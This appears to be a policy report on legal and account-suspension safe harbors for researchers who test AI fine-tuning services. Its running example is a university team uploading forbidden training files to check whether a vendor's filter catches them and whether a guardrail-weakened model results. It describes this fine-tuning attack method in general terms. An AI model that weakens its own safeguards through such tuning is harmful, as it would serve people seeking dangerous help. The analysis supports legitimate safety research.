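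The Hacking Policy Council, a group of experts that campaigns for better legal conditions for security research, mainly addresses governments. Harley Geiger, a member of the Council, and Tanvi Chopra discussed "guardrail hacking" in a post for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law about President Biden's 2023 order on AI. They used the term to mean testing whether an AI model will break through its developer's controls, for instance by giving harmful advice. They found it unclear whether the legal protections for security research covered such tests, and asked government agencies to clarify this and fill any gap.

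In a statement that Longpre and colleagues quote, the Hacking Policy Council also told companies that the industry's norms of allowing time for repairs and not retaliating against good-faith reports should "eventually" apply to AI misalignment. This supports the principle but gives vendors no text to adopt. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, the Council added that testing should be only one part of a safety programme, alongside measures such as risk assessment and incident response plans.

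More recently, the Council urged a federal task force to protect "legitimate security research". The task force is apparently the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The request doesn't settle Geiger and Chopra's earlier question of whether guardrail hacking counts as security research.

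Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, sits on the Council's advisory committee, so HackerOne and the Council shouldn't count as two independent endorsements. Their proposals still complement each other, because a company can waive its own claims but only a government can change the law.

### What fine-tuning adds

None of these texts fully covers the university team's test.

| Text | Uploading forbidden data | Keeping a weakened model | Testing one company's service on another's model |
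|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Probably covered, if the fine-tuning service is in scope | Not addressed | Binds only the company that adopts it |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Probably covered, if the fine-tuning service is in scope | Not addressed | Covers only systems the adopter owns or controls |
| Hacking Policy Council's position | Would fit a law protecting guardrail tests | Not addressed | A change in the law could bind both companies |

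The 2024 proposal covers research into any behaviour of an AI system, including behaviour that the usage policy disallows. It lists attacks through fine-tuning services, including the one by Qi and colleagues, among examples of useful outside research, so it was presumably meant to protect them. But its wording focuses on model outputs, so a vendor could argue that the promise doesn't cover tests of its data filter.

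A vendor can exclude the test more easily by limiting the scope. Under both texts, the company lists the systems that people may examine, and HackerOne says that adopting its safe harbor doesn't change that list. A vendor could therefore display the badge while inviting tests of only its chatbot. The university team should check that the list includes the fine-tuning service before relying on the badge.

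The tuned model is harder to cover in a safe harbor, because it will keep answering harmful questions until someone deletes it. The 2024 duties require researchers to delete other people's data if they come across it, but contain nothing about models. It is also unclear whether deleting the team's models would count as penalising its account, so a vendor might delete them and claim to have kept its promise.

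Protection could also end between training and testing. HackerOne's rule against retroactive withdrawal would protect the training the team had already done, but not necessarily the questions it planned to ask the following month. The Gold Standard applies only to research conducted "while this program is active". With wording like this, if a vendor closed its programme, the team could lose protection for testing models it had made legitimately.

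Suppose Microsoft adopted HackerOne's Gold Standard text and the team fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on Microsoft's service. The safe harbor would probably cover a test of the data filter, because Microsoft controls the filter and the training machines. But Meta developed the model and sets its licence conditions, and the Gold Standard states that it does not bind third parties.

GitHub, a service for storing and sharing software code, partly addresses this problem in its bug bounty terms. It may pass the substance of a report to an affected company, but only after telling the researcher and getting the company's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with their written permission. These terms work well for private bug reports but would help academics less, because they will put their names on a paper. A fine-tuning host should therefore get the developer's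 commitment before the test begins.

### Objections

Vendors worry that attackers will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor would protect only people who obey the law and follow strict rules, and that attackers couldn't show they had done so. In his talk, Longpre added that outsiders can verify whether a researcher met the conditions. Abdo and colleagues had earlier argued that judging conduct afterwards would enable no more misuse than having no safe harbor.

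That reply is convincing for the legal promise. Someone who trains a model to help with fraud gains nothing from a promise that covers only good-faith research, and probably wasn't worried about a contract claim anyway. The reply is less convincing for the promise about accounts, because the attacker may already have the model they wanted by the time anyone judges their conduct.

Suppose 5% of harmful files get past every check and produce a usable weakened model. If the uploads are independent, an attacker's chance of getting at least one such model from *k* uploads is

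$$1 - 0.95^k$$

A vendor that closes the account after five harmful uploads keeps this chance to about 23%. If it lets all 40 run because the customer claims to be a researcher, the chance rises to 87%. Attackers with several accounts can already make more attempts, so a safe harbor would help them less. Still, a vendor should do some check on the identity of people who say they are doing research before it suspends enforcement for them.

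Checking identities and plans costs money, and Longpre and colleagues accept that vendors need a way to tell researchers from attackers without spending much. But few groups are likely to want to test a fine-tuning service. If 100 teams applied in a year and each plan took four hours to review, the reviews would take 400 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job. A vendor that already runs a bug bounty could afford that. Expert advice on the most dangerous files would cost more, but most plans could avoid using such files.

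A more troubling objection is that the test itself creates a dangerous model. The vendor keeps some control because it can switch the model off. Attackers already have open-weight models, so a model of similar ability with weakened safeguards that only three people can use adds little danger.

This reply gets weaker as the hosted model becomes more capable than any model people can download. For its strongest models, a vendor could reasonably exclude detailed files on biological weapons and instead accept invented instructions that only look dangerous. The team would learn less from these, because a filter might treat real and invented instructions differently, and the team would have to report this limitation in its paper.

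The last objection is that a company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. Longpre and colleagues agree, noting that some requests to a model, especially for images and video, are illegal in some countries whatever their purpose. They recommend that governments issue guidance or, where necessary, legislate.

The US Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research fills only part of this gap. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports Cohen's view that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". In April 2024, HackerOne asked the Department to consider a charging policy for people who test AI safety (HackerOne, 2024). The Hacking Policy Council also warned in August 2023 that state prosecutors can bring cases that federal prosecutors would decline, according to *Advocacy and Activism*, a list of policy campaigns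 by security researchers.

A safe harbor is still worth having despite these limits, because the vendor is the party most likely to object to the university team's test and the only one that can close the team's account. Any description of the safe harbor should state the limits accurately.

### Approval beforehand or judgment afterwards

Longpre and colleagues offer vendors two ways to run the technical safe harbor. One is pre-review, in which an independent body approves researchers before they start. Universities, government bodies or civil society groups could do this, and each could authorise its own network of researchers through its own API keys, which would let the vendor trace any misuse to the organisation responsible. The University of Michigan has already acted as the intermediary for outside research on Meta's social media data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models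 had separately proposed a board to review requests for deeper access to AI models.

Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme through which AI developers already share credits with researchers, to help choose the partner organisations. They acknowledged that the arrangement would fail if vendors accepted only a few partners or kept out their critics. Another risk is that a university held responsible for its researchers' misuse may approve only mild tests.

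Under post-review, researchers start testing without asking for approval, and a fair appeal corrects any mistaken suspension. The vendor publishes its criteria, answers appeals within a set time and gives reasons, ideally after an independent review. This avoids delays, and the vendor gets no advance notice that might lead it to watch the account more closely. But the researcher learns only after the test whether the reviewers agree it was in good faith.

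The legal promise can rely on a review after the testing, because a lawsuit takes months and a judge can examine the team's plan and log before anyone pays damages. Protecting accounts from suspension requires an earlier check, because a suspension takes effect immediately and an attacker can start using a weakened model right away.

Longpre and colleagues also sketch a process that combines advance registration with appeals. For fine-tuning, an independent registrar could check a testing team's identity and plan, then record its account ID without sharing the ID with the vendor. The vendor would screen the account like any other. If it suspended the account, the registrar would confirm that the test was registered, and the vendor would restore access.

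If the vendor closes the account after 12 harmful files, as in the earlier example, the team could report how soon the closure came and then complete the other 28 uploads. An unregistered attacker would stay locked out. The arrangement depends on some trust, since the team opens its account under its real names and a determined vendor could find it. The registrar could reassure the vendor by telling it how many tests were under way and on what subjects.

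### A clause for the 60 files

A vendor could add the following text to its vulnerability disclosure policy, replacing "the registrar" with the name of an independent body. A lawyer would need to adapt the text to the country and the service.

1. *Scope.* This clause covers our fine-tuning service, including its data filter, its training jobs and its checks on tuned models. Registered testers may upload data that our usage policy forbids, within the limits of their plan. They may not upload private data about real people, or anything that is illegal to possess or send.
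2. *Registration.* Before the first upload, testers give the registrar their names, their account ID and a plan listing the number and kinds of files. The registrar tells us the account ID only if we suspend the account or show a risk of serious harm.
3. *Legal claims.* We authorise tests that follow this clause, whether or not they find a flaw, and waive any term that would forbid them. We will not sue the testers or their institution. We will report them to the authorities only where the law requires it.
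4. *Accounts.* We will apply our normal screening and may refuse any file or block any tuned model. We will not otherwise penalise the account. If we suspend it, we will preserve its contents and restore access within five working days after the registrar confirms the test.
5. *Tuned models.* Testers may question a released model until 30 days after they report their results. Only people named in the plan may use it, and they may not connect it to any product or agent. The testers and we will then delete our copies.
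6. *Other developers.* This clause covers another company's base model only if that company has accepted paragraph 3 in writing. We list those models here.
7. *Publication.* Testers will report to us first and may publish their overall results after 90 days.
8. *Disputes and changes.* The registrar decides whether a test followed this clause. We may close it to new tests, but registered tests keep its protection.

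The first paragraph names each part of the service so that nobody can later claim the promise covered only the model's answers. The team's plan would list the 20 harmless controls as well as the 40 harmful files. The exclusions are there because a vendor can't authorise a crime or waive other people's privacy rights.

The exception for serious harm in the second paragraph lets a vendor identify an account quickly in an emergency. Without it, few vendors would accept a registrar that withheld the ID. The registrar should ask for evidence, or vendors could routinely use the exception to find out who is testing.

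The third paragraph includes the institution because the contract for a university account binds the university. The words "We authorise" are also useful outside the United States, such as under Britain's Computer Misuse Act. The paragraph does not commit the vendor to paying the team's costs if a third party sues. The university could ask for that, but a small vendor might refuse to publish a clause that exposed it to open-ended costs.

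The fourth paragraph keeps the screening on and lets the vendor correct an ordinary mistake. Five working days is long enough for the registrar and the vendor to talk, and short enough that a suspension wouldn't ruin a test lasting several weeks. The words about preserving contents matter most, because a team that loses a model can't assume a retrained one will behave the same way.

Keeping the weakened models for thirty days after the report gives the vendor time to examine them while the team can still answer questions. A shorter period would be safer if the models turned out to be dangerous, and the vendor and the registrar could agree on one for a particular plan. Limiting access to named users also gives the registrar a definite list of people to check if harmful answers later appear elsewhere.

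Paragraph 6 would probably take the longest to put into practice, because Microsoft would need Meta's agreement before it could list Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the meantime, Microsoft could offer the clause for its own MAI models without anyone else's consent. The team would then be testing Microsoft's screening on a model it can't copy for its private experiment, and would have to decide whether the legal protection was worth the weaker comparison.

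The 90 days in the seventh paragraph apply only to overall results, and the team and the vendor would set a separate date for sensitive details. If the vendor could also veto the overall results, the clause would no longer protect independent research.

Under the last paragraph, neither side judges its own conduct. If the vendor pays the registrar, the fee should not depend on how many tests the registrar approves or how disputes end. The vendor can still stop protecting future research. If it shut down the fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing, it could withdraw the clause the same day, but it could not sue the university over jobs the team had already run.

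## How vendors and lawmakers have responded

No major AI vendor appears to have published a clause that would cover the university team's test. OpenAI has come closest by promising legal protection for research on "model issues", while Anthropic still decides for itself who has acted in good faith. American lawmakers have given AI developers new duties without protecting the people who test their products. The European Union's voluntary code protects some outside evaluators, though probably not this team.

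### Four questions to ask of a policy

Vendors publish their promises to researchers in bug bounty rules, disclosure policies and separate safe harbor pages. A team can judge any of these texts by asking:

1. *Does it cover model behaviour?* The promise should mention something like "model safety" or "unintended outputs". If it covers only security vulnerabilities, the vendor can argue that a filter that misses harmful data is outside it.
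2. *Does it cover fine-tuning?* The list of systems should include the fine-tuning service, and the permitted acts should include uploading data that the usage policy forbids.
3. *Does it limit account suspension?* A promise not to sue leaves the vendor free to close the account.
4. *Who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith?* If the vendor decides alone, it can withdraw its protection after seeing the results.

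The order matters because a promise about accounts doesn't help a team whose test is out of scope. The team should also note the date of the text and save a copy. In the table, "unconfirmed" marks a point the team should settle with the company in writing before relying on its policy.

| Company and policy | Date | Model behaviour | Fine-tuning | Account suspension | Who decides good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
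| OpenAI, security bounty rules | November 2025 | Yes, "model issues research" | Not named | No promise in the rules of engagement | Not stated in the rules of engagement |
| Anthropic, bug bounty policy | May 7, 2026 | No | Not named | No promise | Anthropic alone |
| Google, AI bounty | October 2025 | No | No invitation to upload harmful data | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | September 2025 | Accepts reports but rarely rewards them | No invitation to upload harmful data | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
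| Meta, bug bounty | Scope as of late 2026 | Only privacy or security problems | No invitation to upload harmful data | Unconfirmed | Meta alone, as of March 2024 |
| IBM, safe harbor policy | February 20, 2025 | Only as a security flaw | Not named in its definition of research | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

None of the six clearly covers the team's test. The vendors' known changes since October 2026 have concerned other matters. Anthropic loosened its restrictions for verified security teams, and OpenAI raised its bounty rewards and revised its usage policy.

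### How OpenAI changed its safe harbor

After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor. The researchers reported the change but thought it was still unclear which activities OpenAI protected. Two of the other companies they compared, Inflection and Midjourney, had no safe harbor.

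By November 2025 OpenAI had changed the wording to "model issues research", which it promises to protect if the researcher follows its bounty rules. Dropping the word "academic" may help people who work outside universities. But OpenAI does not define a model issue, and nearly all its examples concern what a model says or pretends to do in response to a prompt. The team could argue that a tuned model that answers dangerous questions is a model issue. A filter that accepts a harmful training file is a separate program, and none of OpenAI's examples resemble that kind of failure. The promise might therefore cover the questions the team asks its tuned models but not the training files it uploads.

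OpenAI's rules of engagement are better than Anthropic's on good faith. OpenAI keeps "sole discretion" over the priority of a report and the size of the reward, but those rules do not claim sole discretion over whether a researcher acted in good faith. They do set conditions, such as that researchers lose the safe harbor if they use threats to get a response. OpenAI also gives an email address for research papers on model safety, which it may reward "in some very limited cases". The team could use that address to ask whether the safe harbor covers training files.

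OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated on November 20, 2025, has no passage on model safety and refers researchers to the bounty rules. On the same day, OpenAI published a policy on CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for known software flaws. That policy excludes model safety problems, including jailbreaks and "policy bypasses", which OpenAI asks people to report through "dedicated channels" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally does not reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers.

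A fine-tuning filter that lets harmful files through would probably fall under both exclusions, so the flaw would have no public identifier and the team's paper might be the only public record of it. The exclusions only determine which flaws get an identifier, so they don't cancel the legal promise in the bounty rules.

### Why Anthropic's discretion matters

Anthropic has kept the sole discretion to judge good faith that it and Meta held in March 2024. It reserves "final and sole discretion" in both its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on February 14, 2025, and its bug bounty policy of May 2026. In both, it says it will "generally presume" good faith in people who follow the rules. This helps a researcher who reports an ordinary bug, but Anthropic can set the presumption aside.

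Anthropic's promise is also narrow. Its disclosure policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and any system that a third party operates. A test of Claude fine-tuning on Amazon's Bedrock platform would fall outside the policy both because it tests a model and because Amazon operates the service.

Another of Anthropic's conditions is that researchers must not exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. This is sensible for security bugs in ordinary software, where reading one exposed record is enough to show that a database is open, but it suits fine-tuning badly. One accepted harmful file proves that a filter can fail but gives almost no information about how often it does. After one upload and one acceptance, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. A safe harbor for fine-tuning tests therefore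 has to allow repeated uploads so that researchers can measure how often filters fail.

Anthropic's rule on policy changes has a similar gap, because it keeps the old policy only for flaws that a researcher disclosed before the update. A team halfway through its uploads when the policy changed would have disclosed nothing yet, so it could not rely on the old terms.

HackerOne listed Anthropic's older disclosure programme as protected by its Gold Standard, but the programme's terms conflicted with that standard. HackerOne says in its guide to the standard that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith, and Anthropic reserved that power for itself. Anthropic closed the programme in May 2026 and moved reports to its newer bug bounty. In the bounty's entry, the fields for the Gold Standard and for HackerOne's AI safe harbor are both blank, though this doesn't show that Anthropic rejected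 either one.

### Meta, Microsoft, Google and IBM

Meta waives conflicting terms for tests within its bug bounty's scope, which gives fairly strong protection to a small range of tests. Evidence from March 2024 indicates that Meta kept sole discretion to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, but this may have changed.

Microsoft promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its bounty terms, but the promise covers only research within the scope of its bounties. Neither Microsoft's Copilot bounty nor Google's AI bounty invites harmful uploads, so a team that wants to test either company's fine-tuning service should ask for permission rather than rely on a bounty.

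IBM hosts other developers' models as well as its own and lets customers tune some of them. IBM (2025) defines good-faith security research in nearly the same words as the US Justice Department, but adds IBM to the parties the research must avoid harming ("individuals, the public, and IBM"). Few researchers would object if this means damage to IBM's systems. But a paper that reported weak screening could drive away customers, and IBM might call that harm too. IBM could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "IBM's systems and data". The team would have to ask IBM which meaning it intends, and whether a failed training-data filter counts as a "security flaw or vulnerability".

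### Who has adopted HackerOne's framework

Companies that adopt HackerOne's AI framework, launched in January 2026, accept its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. The statement covers model behaviour well, since researchers may investigate a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". A test can therefore qualify even if it finds nothing wrong. The statement mentions training only as conduct that may not qualify, when someone trains or duplicates a system "to create a competing product or service". A temporary model that researchers measure and then delete is not such a product. The statement contains no promise about accounts.

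The statement protects research that someone has "reported to us while this program is active". The team should therefore send a report before the company closes the programme, even if the service stops all 40 harmful files. A second weakness is that the rule that neither side should decide good faith alone appears in HackerOne's guide but not in the statement. A company could adopt the statement and later argue that it had never accepted the rule.

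A limited search found no company publicly named as an adopter of the AI framework. HackerOne gives the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the United States Postal Service as examples of organisations that offer researchers a safe harbor, but does not say that any of them has adopted the AI version. Johnson, who covered the launch for the news site CyberScoop, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment, and neither had replied when he published. Their lack of reply is poor evidence that they oppose the framework, but neither appears to have announced a decision since.

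To adopt HackerOne's framework, most of the large vendors would have to copy its wording into their own rules. OpenAI runs its bounty on Bugcrowd, a rival platform, while Google, Microsoft and Meta run their own. Anthropic could adopt the framework most easily of the five, because its bounty is already on HackerOne.

The Gold Standard gives some idea of how fast such a text spreads. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of the 590 programmes visible to a researcher's account (29%) had adopted it three and a half years after the Gold Standard's launch. The count comes from the makers of an automated security-testing tool, and nobody appears to have checked it. The AI version may spread more slowly, because HackerOne turns the Gold Standard on by default for new programmes, while companies must opt in to the AI one.

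pwnkit also found that 20 of the 21 programmes it rated most open to automated testing had the Gold Standard. That result says little about whether safe harbors make companies more welcoming, because pwnkit counted the Gold Standard towards the rating.

In its audit, pwnkit counted 131 programmes that ban automated tools and only two that expressly allow them. A team that plans to upload its 60 files with a script should therefore check for such a ban, even if the programme has the AI badge.

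HackerOne can also discipline people who send reports through its platform. According to pwnkit, a May 2026 update to the code of conduct sets penalties for misusing AI in reports: a final warning, then a 12-month suspension, then a permanent ban. The listed kinds of misuse include out-of-scope reports. pwnkit dated its post May 6 but gives May 11 as the date of the update, so the code itself is worth checking. A company's safe harbor does not bind HackerOne, so a team that used an AI tool to write up a filter failure and sent it to a programme that excludes such problems could keep its vendor account and still get a warning from HackerOne.

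### Embedded evaluators and uninvited researchers

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to embedding third-party evaluators. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would match that commitment.

Embedded evaluators work with the company's permission, so they have little need of a safe harbor. A pledge to admit them does not help uninvited researchers, who need a safe harbor because the company has not agreed to their tests. Those researchers still face the same terms of service and automated suspensions.

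The two would also learn different things. Suppose an embedded evaluator tested a random sample of 500 tuned models that the vendor had released to customers, and five answered dangerous questions. The estimated share would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. Outsiders could not produce that estimate because they see only their own models. But the evaluator would not know how many harmful files the screening had stopped, since customers don't label their uploads as harmful. The university team knows which 40 of its files are harmful because it wrote them.

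The team also uses the service as an ordinary customer would, so it learns whether the company sends a warning, how soon it closes the account, and what a tuned model can do before then. An evaluator inside the company could examine these systems in the logs, but would have trouble experiencing them as a customer the company wasn't expecting.

Earlier arrangements show that the details matter. Johnson describes OpenAI's network of outside red teamers, whom the company selects and assigns to particular projects. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year. The university team would need ten hours just to write its 600 training examples at one a minute, before uploading any of them.

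Embedding evaluators at a vendor could still help outside researchers. An evaluator with access to the logs could confirm which check had stopped a file, or whether the vendor had treated a known test account more strictly than others. The vendor would have to let evaluators examine the fine-tuning service and publish what they found. The team should ask about both before dropping its own test because of the pledges.

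### State laws in the United States

State legislatures have concentrated on large developers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills across seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law by August 24, 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Their requirements for developers include publishing safety frameworks, reducing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. None of the ten bills makes researchers liable for anything or contains a safe harbor for good-faith, authorised security research that uses a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models).

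Disclose.io asked about people who use such a model to test other systems. The university team is testing a model service, so the review does not directly answer the team's question. But nothing in the review suggests that any of the ten would stop a vendor from suspending the team.

The bills describe dangerous cyberattacks in two main ways. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has not become law, covers an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and makes no exception for authorised work. California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut cover a model acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That wording excludes a test that a person directs, but an automated scanner on an authorised job might be covered.

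Michigan's bill sets the threshold for harm at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the California approach lowers the first figure to 50. Disclose.io accepts that, read literally, such bills have nothing to do with ordinary vulnerability research. But it worries that developers required to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks may restrict any capability that could contribute to one, and so refuse legitimate researchers too.

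Disclose.io labels this an inference, and it is plausible. But the developers were already refusing requests for help with hacking before anyone drafted these bills, so it would be hard to show how much the laws added.

The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning and is just as uncertain. A developer with a legal duty to reduce catastrophic risk has a reason to screen training files more strictly and close suspicious accounts sooner. If it did so, these laws would affect fine-tuning indirectly. Nothing connects them to OpenAI's decision to close its own fine-tuning service.

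New York's law and the Massachusetts bill apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so they would probably not cover a small company that tunes open-weight models for customers.

### Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack

Of the ten measures, only Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 includes authorisation in its definition of a cyberattack. Access to a computer, system or network counts only if it is "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system.

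If the vendor has approved the university team's 60 uploads, the test is authorised and cannot meet this definition. Otherwise, the vendor could argue that the forbidden files went beyond the access it had granted, but it would still have to identify data or a system that the team had impaired. That would be about as hard as proving damage under the CFAA.

The definition therefore seems to exclude the test even if the team has no permission. But the definition only helps determine which risks a developer must plan for, so the vendor in Connecticut can still close the team's account. Disclose.io recommends the definition to other legislatures but points out that a safe harbor would go further, by requiring the developer not to treat an authorised test as misuse.

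### Federal guidance and proposals

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, asked Congress to protect good-faith research on generative AI. Congress appears not to have passed such a law. In 2024, the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Copyright Office to extend its exemption for security research to AI safety, but the Office refused that October.

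The most supportive federal text is draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it recommends that developers protect outsiders who research the safety of their models, partly by publishing clear rules for reporting "model safety issues". The guidance fits the team's work better than the Justice Department's charging policy, which refers to security flaws.

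The guidance has no legal force, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the practices as voluntary. NIST released a second draft in January 2025 and took comments on it until March 15. The wording of the practice may differ between drafts, so the team should quote it from the edition it sends to a vendor. The guidance would protect a fine-tuning test only if the vendor adopted the recommendation and included the fine-tuning service in its policy. Its practical value is in negotiation, where a university can say it is asking for something the US government's own experts have recommended.

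### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the possibility of serious harm on a large scale. Developers can meet those duties in one way by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which its drafters call a "voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and IBM have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

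A company that signs the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must accept outside evaluation. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, the drafters discussed removing this requirement but kept it in the final version. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions in the code's safety chapter. A company can skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could become a loophole if companies set the qualifications too high.

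The same chapter requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" over those evaluators' tests or published findings, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions. For instance, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model or misuse confidential user data, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

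Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an account. If so, this promise goes further than the confirmed terms of any vendor policy in the table, and the publication rule is stricter than the usual 90 days. But the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. A university team would have good protection if it applied and was accepted, but only a weak claim to protection if it opened an account and began uploading without applying.

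The chapter also concerns only some models. Under the AI Act, regulators presume systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and then by six. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has 70 billion parameters, and Meta reports about 15 trillion tokens:

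$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

The Llama model that the team tested on Microsoft's service is below the threshold, so the chapter probably would not apply to that test even if Meta had signed. It is more likely to apply to a test of GPT-5, since OpenAI and Microsoft have both signed. But the chapter's access rule concerns versions of the model, so a company could meet it without letting anyone test how it screens customers' training files.

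Tuning a model should not make the team a provider with duties of its own under the Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests treating a customer as the provider of a modified model only if the tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Tuning on files of ten examples each uses far less than that.
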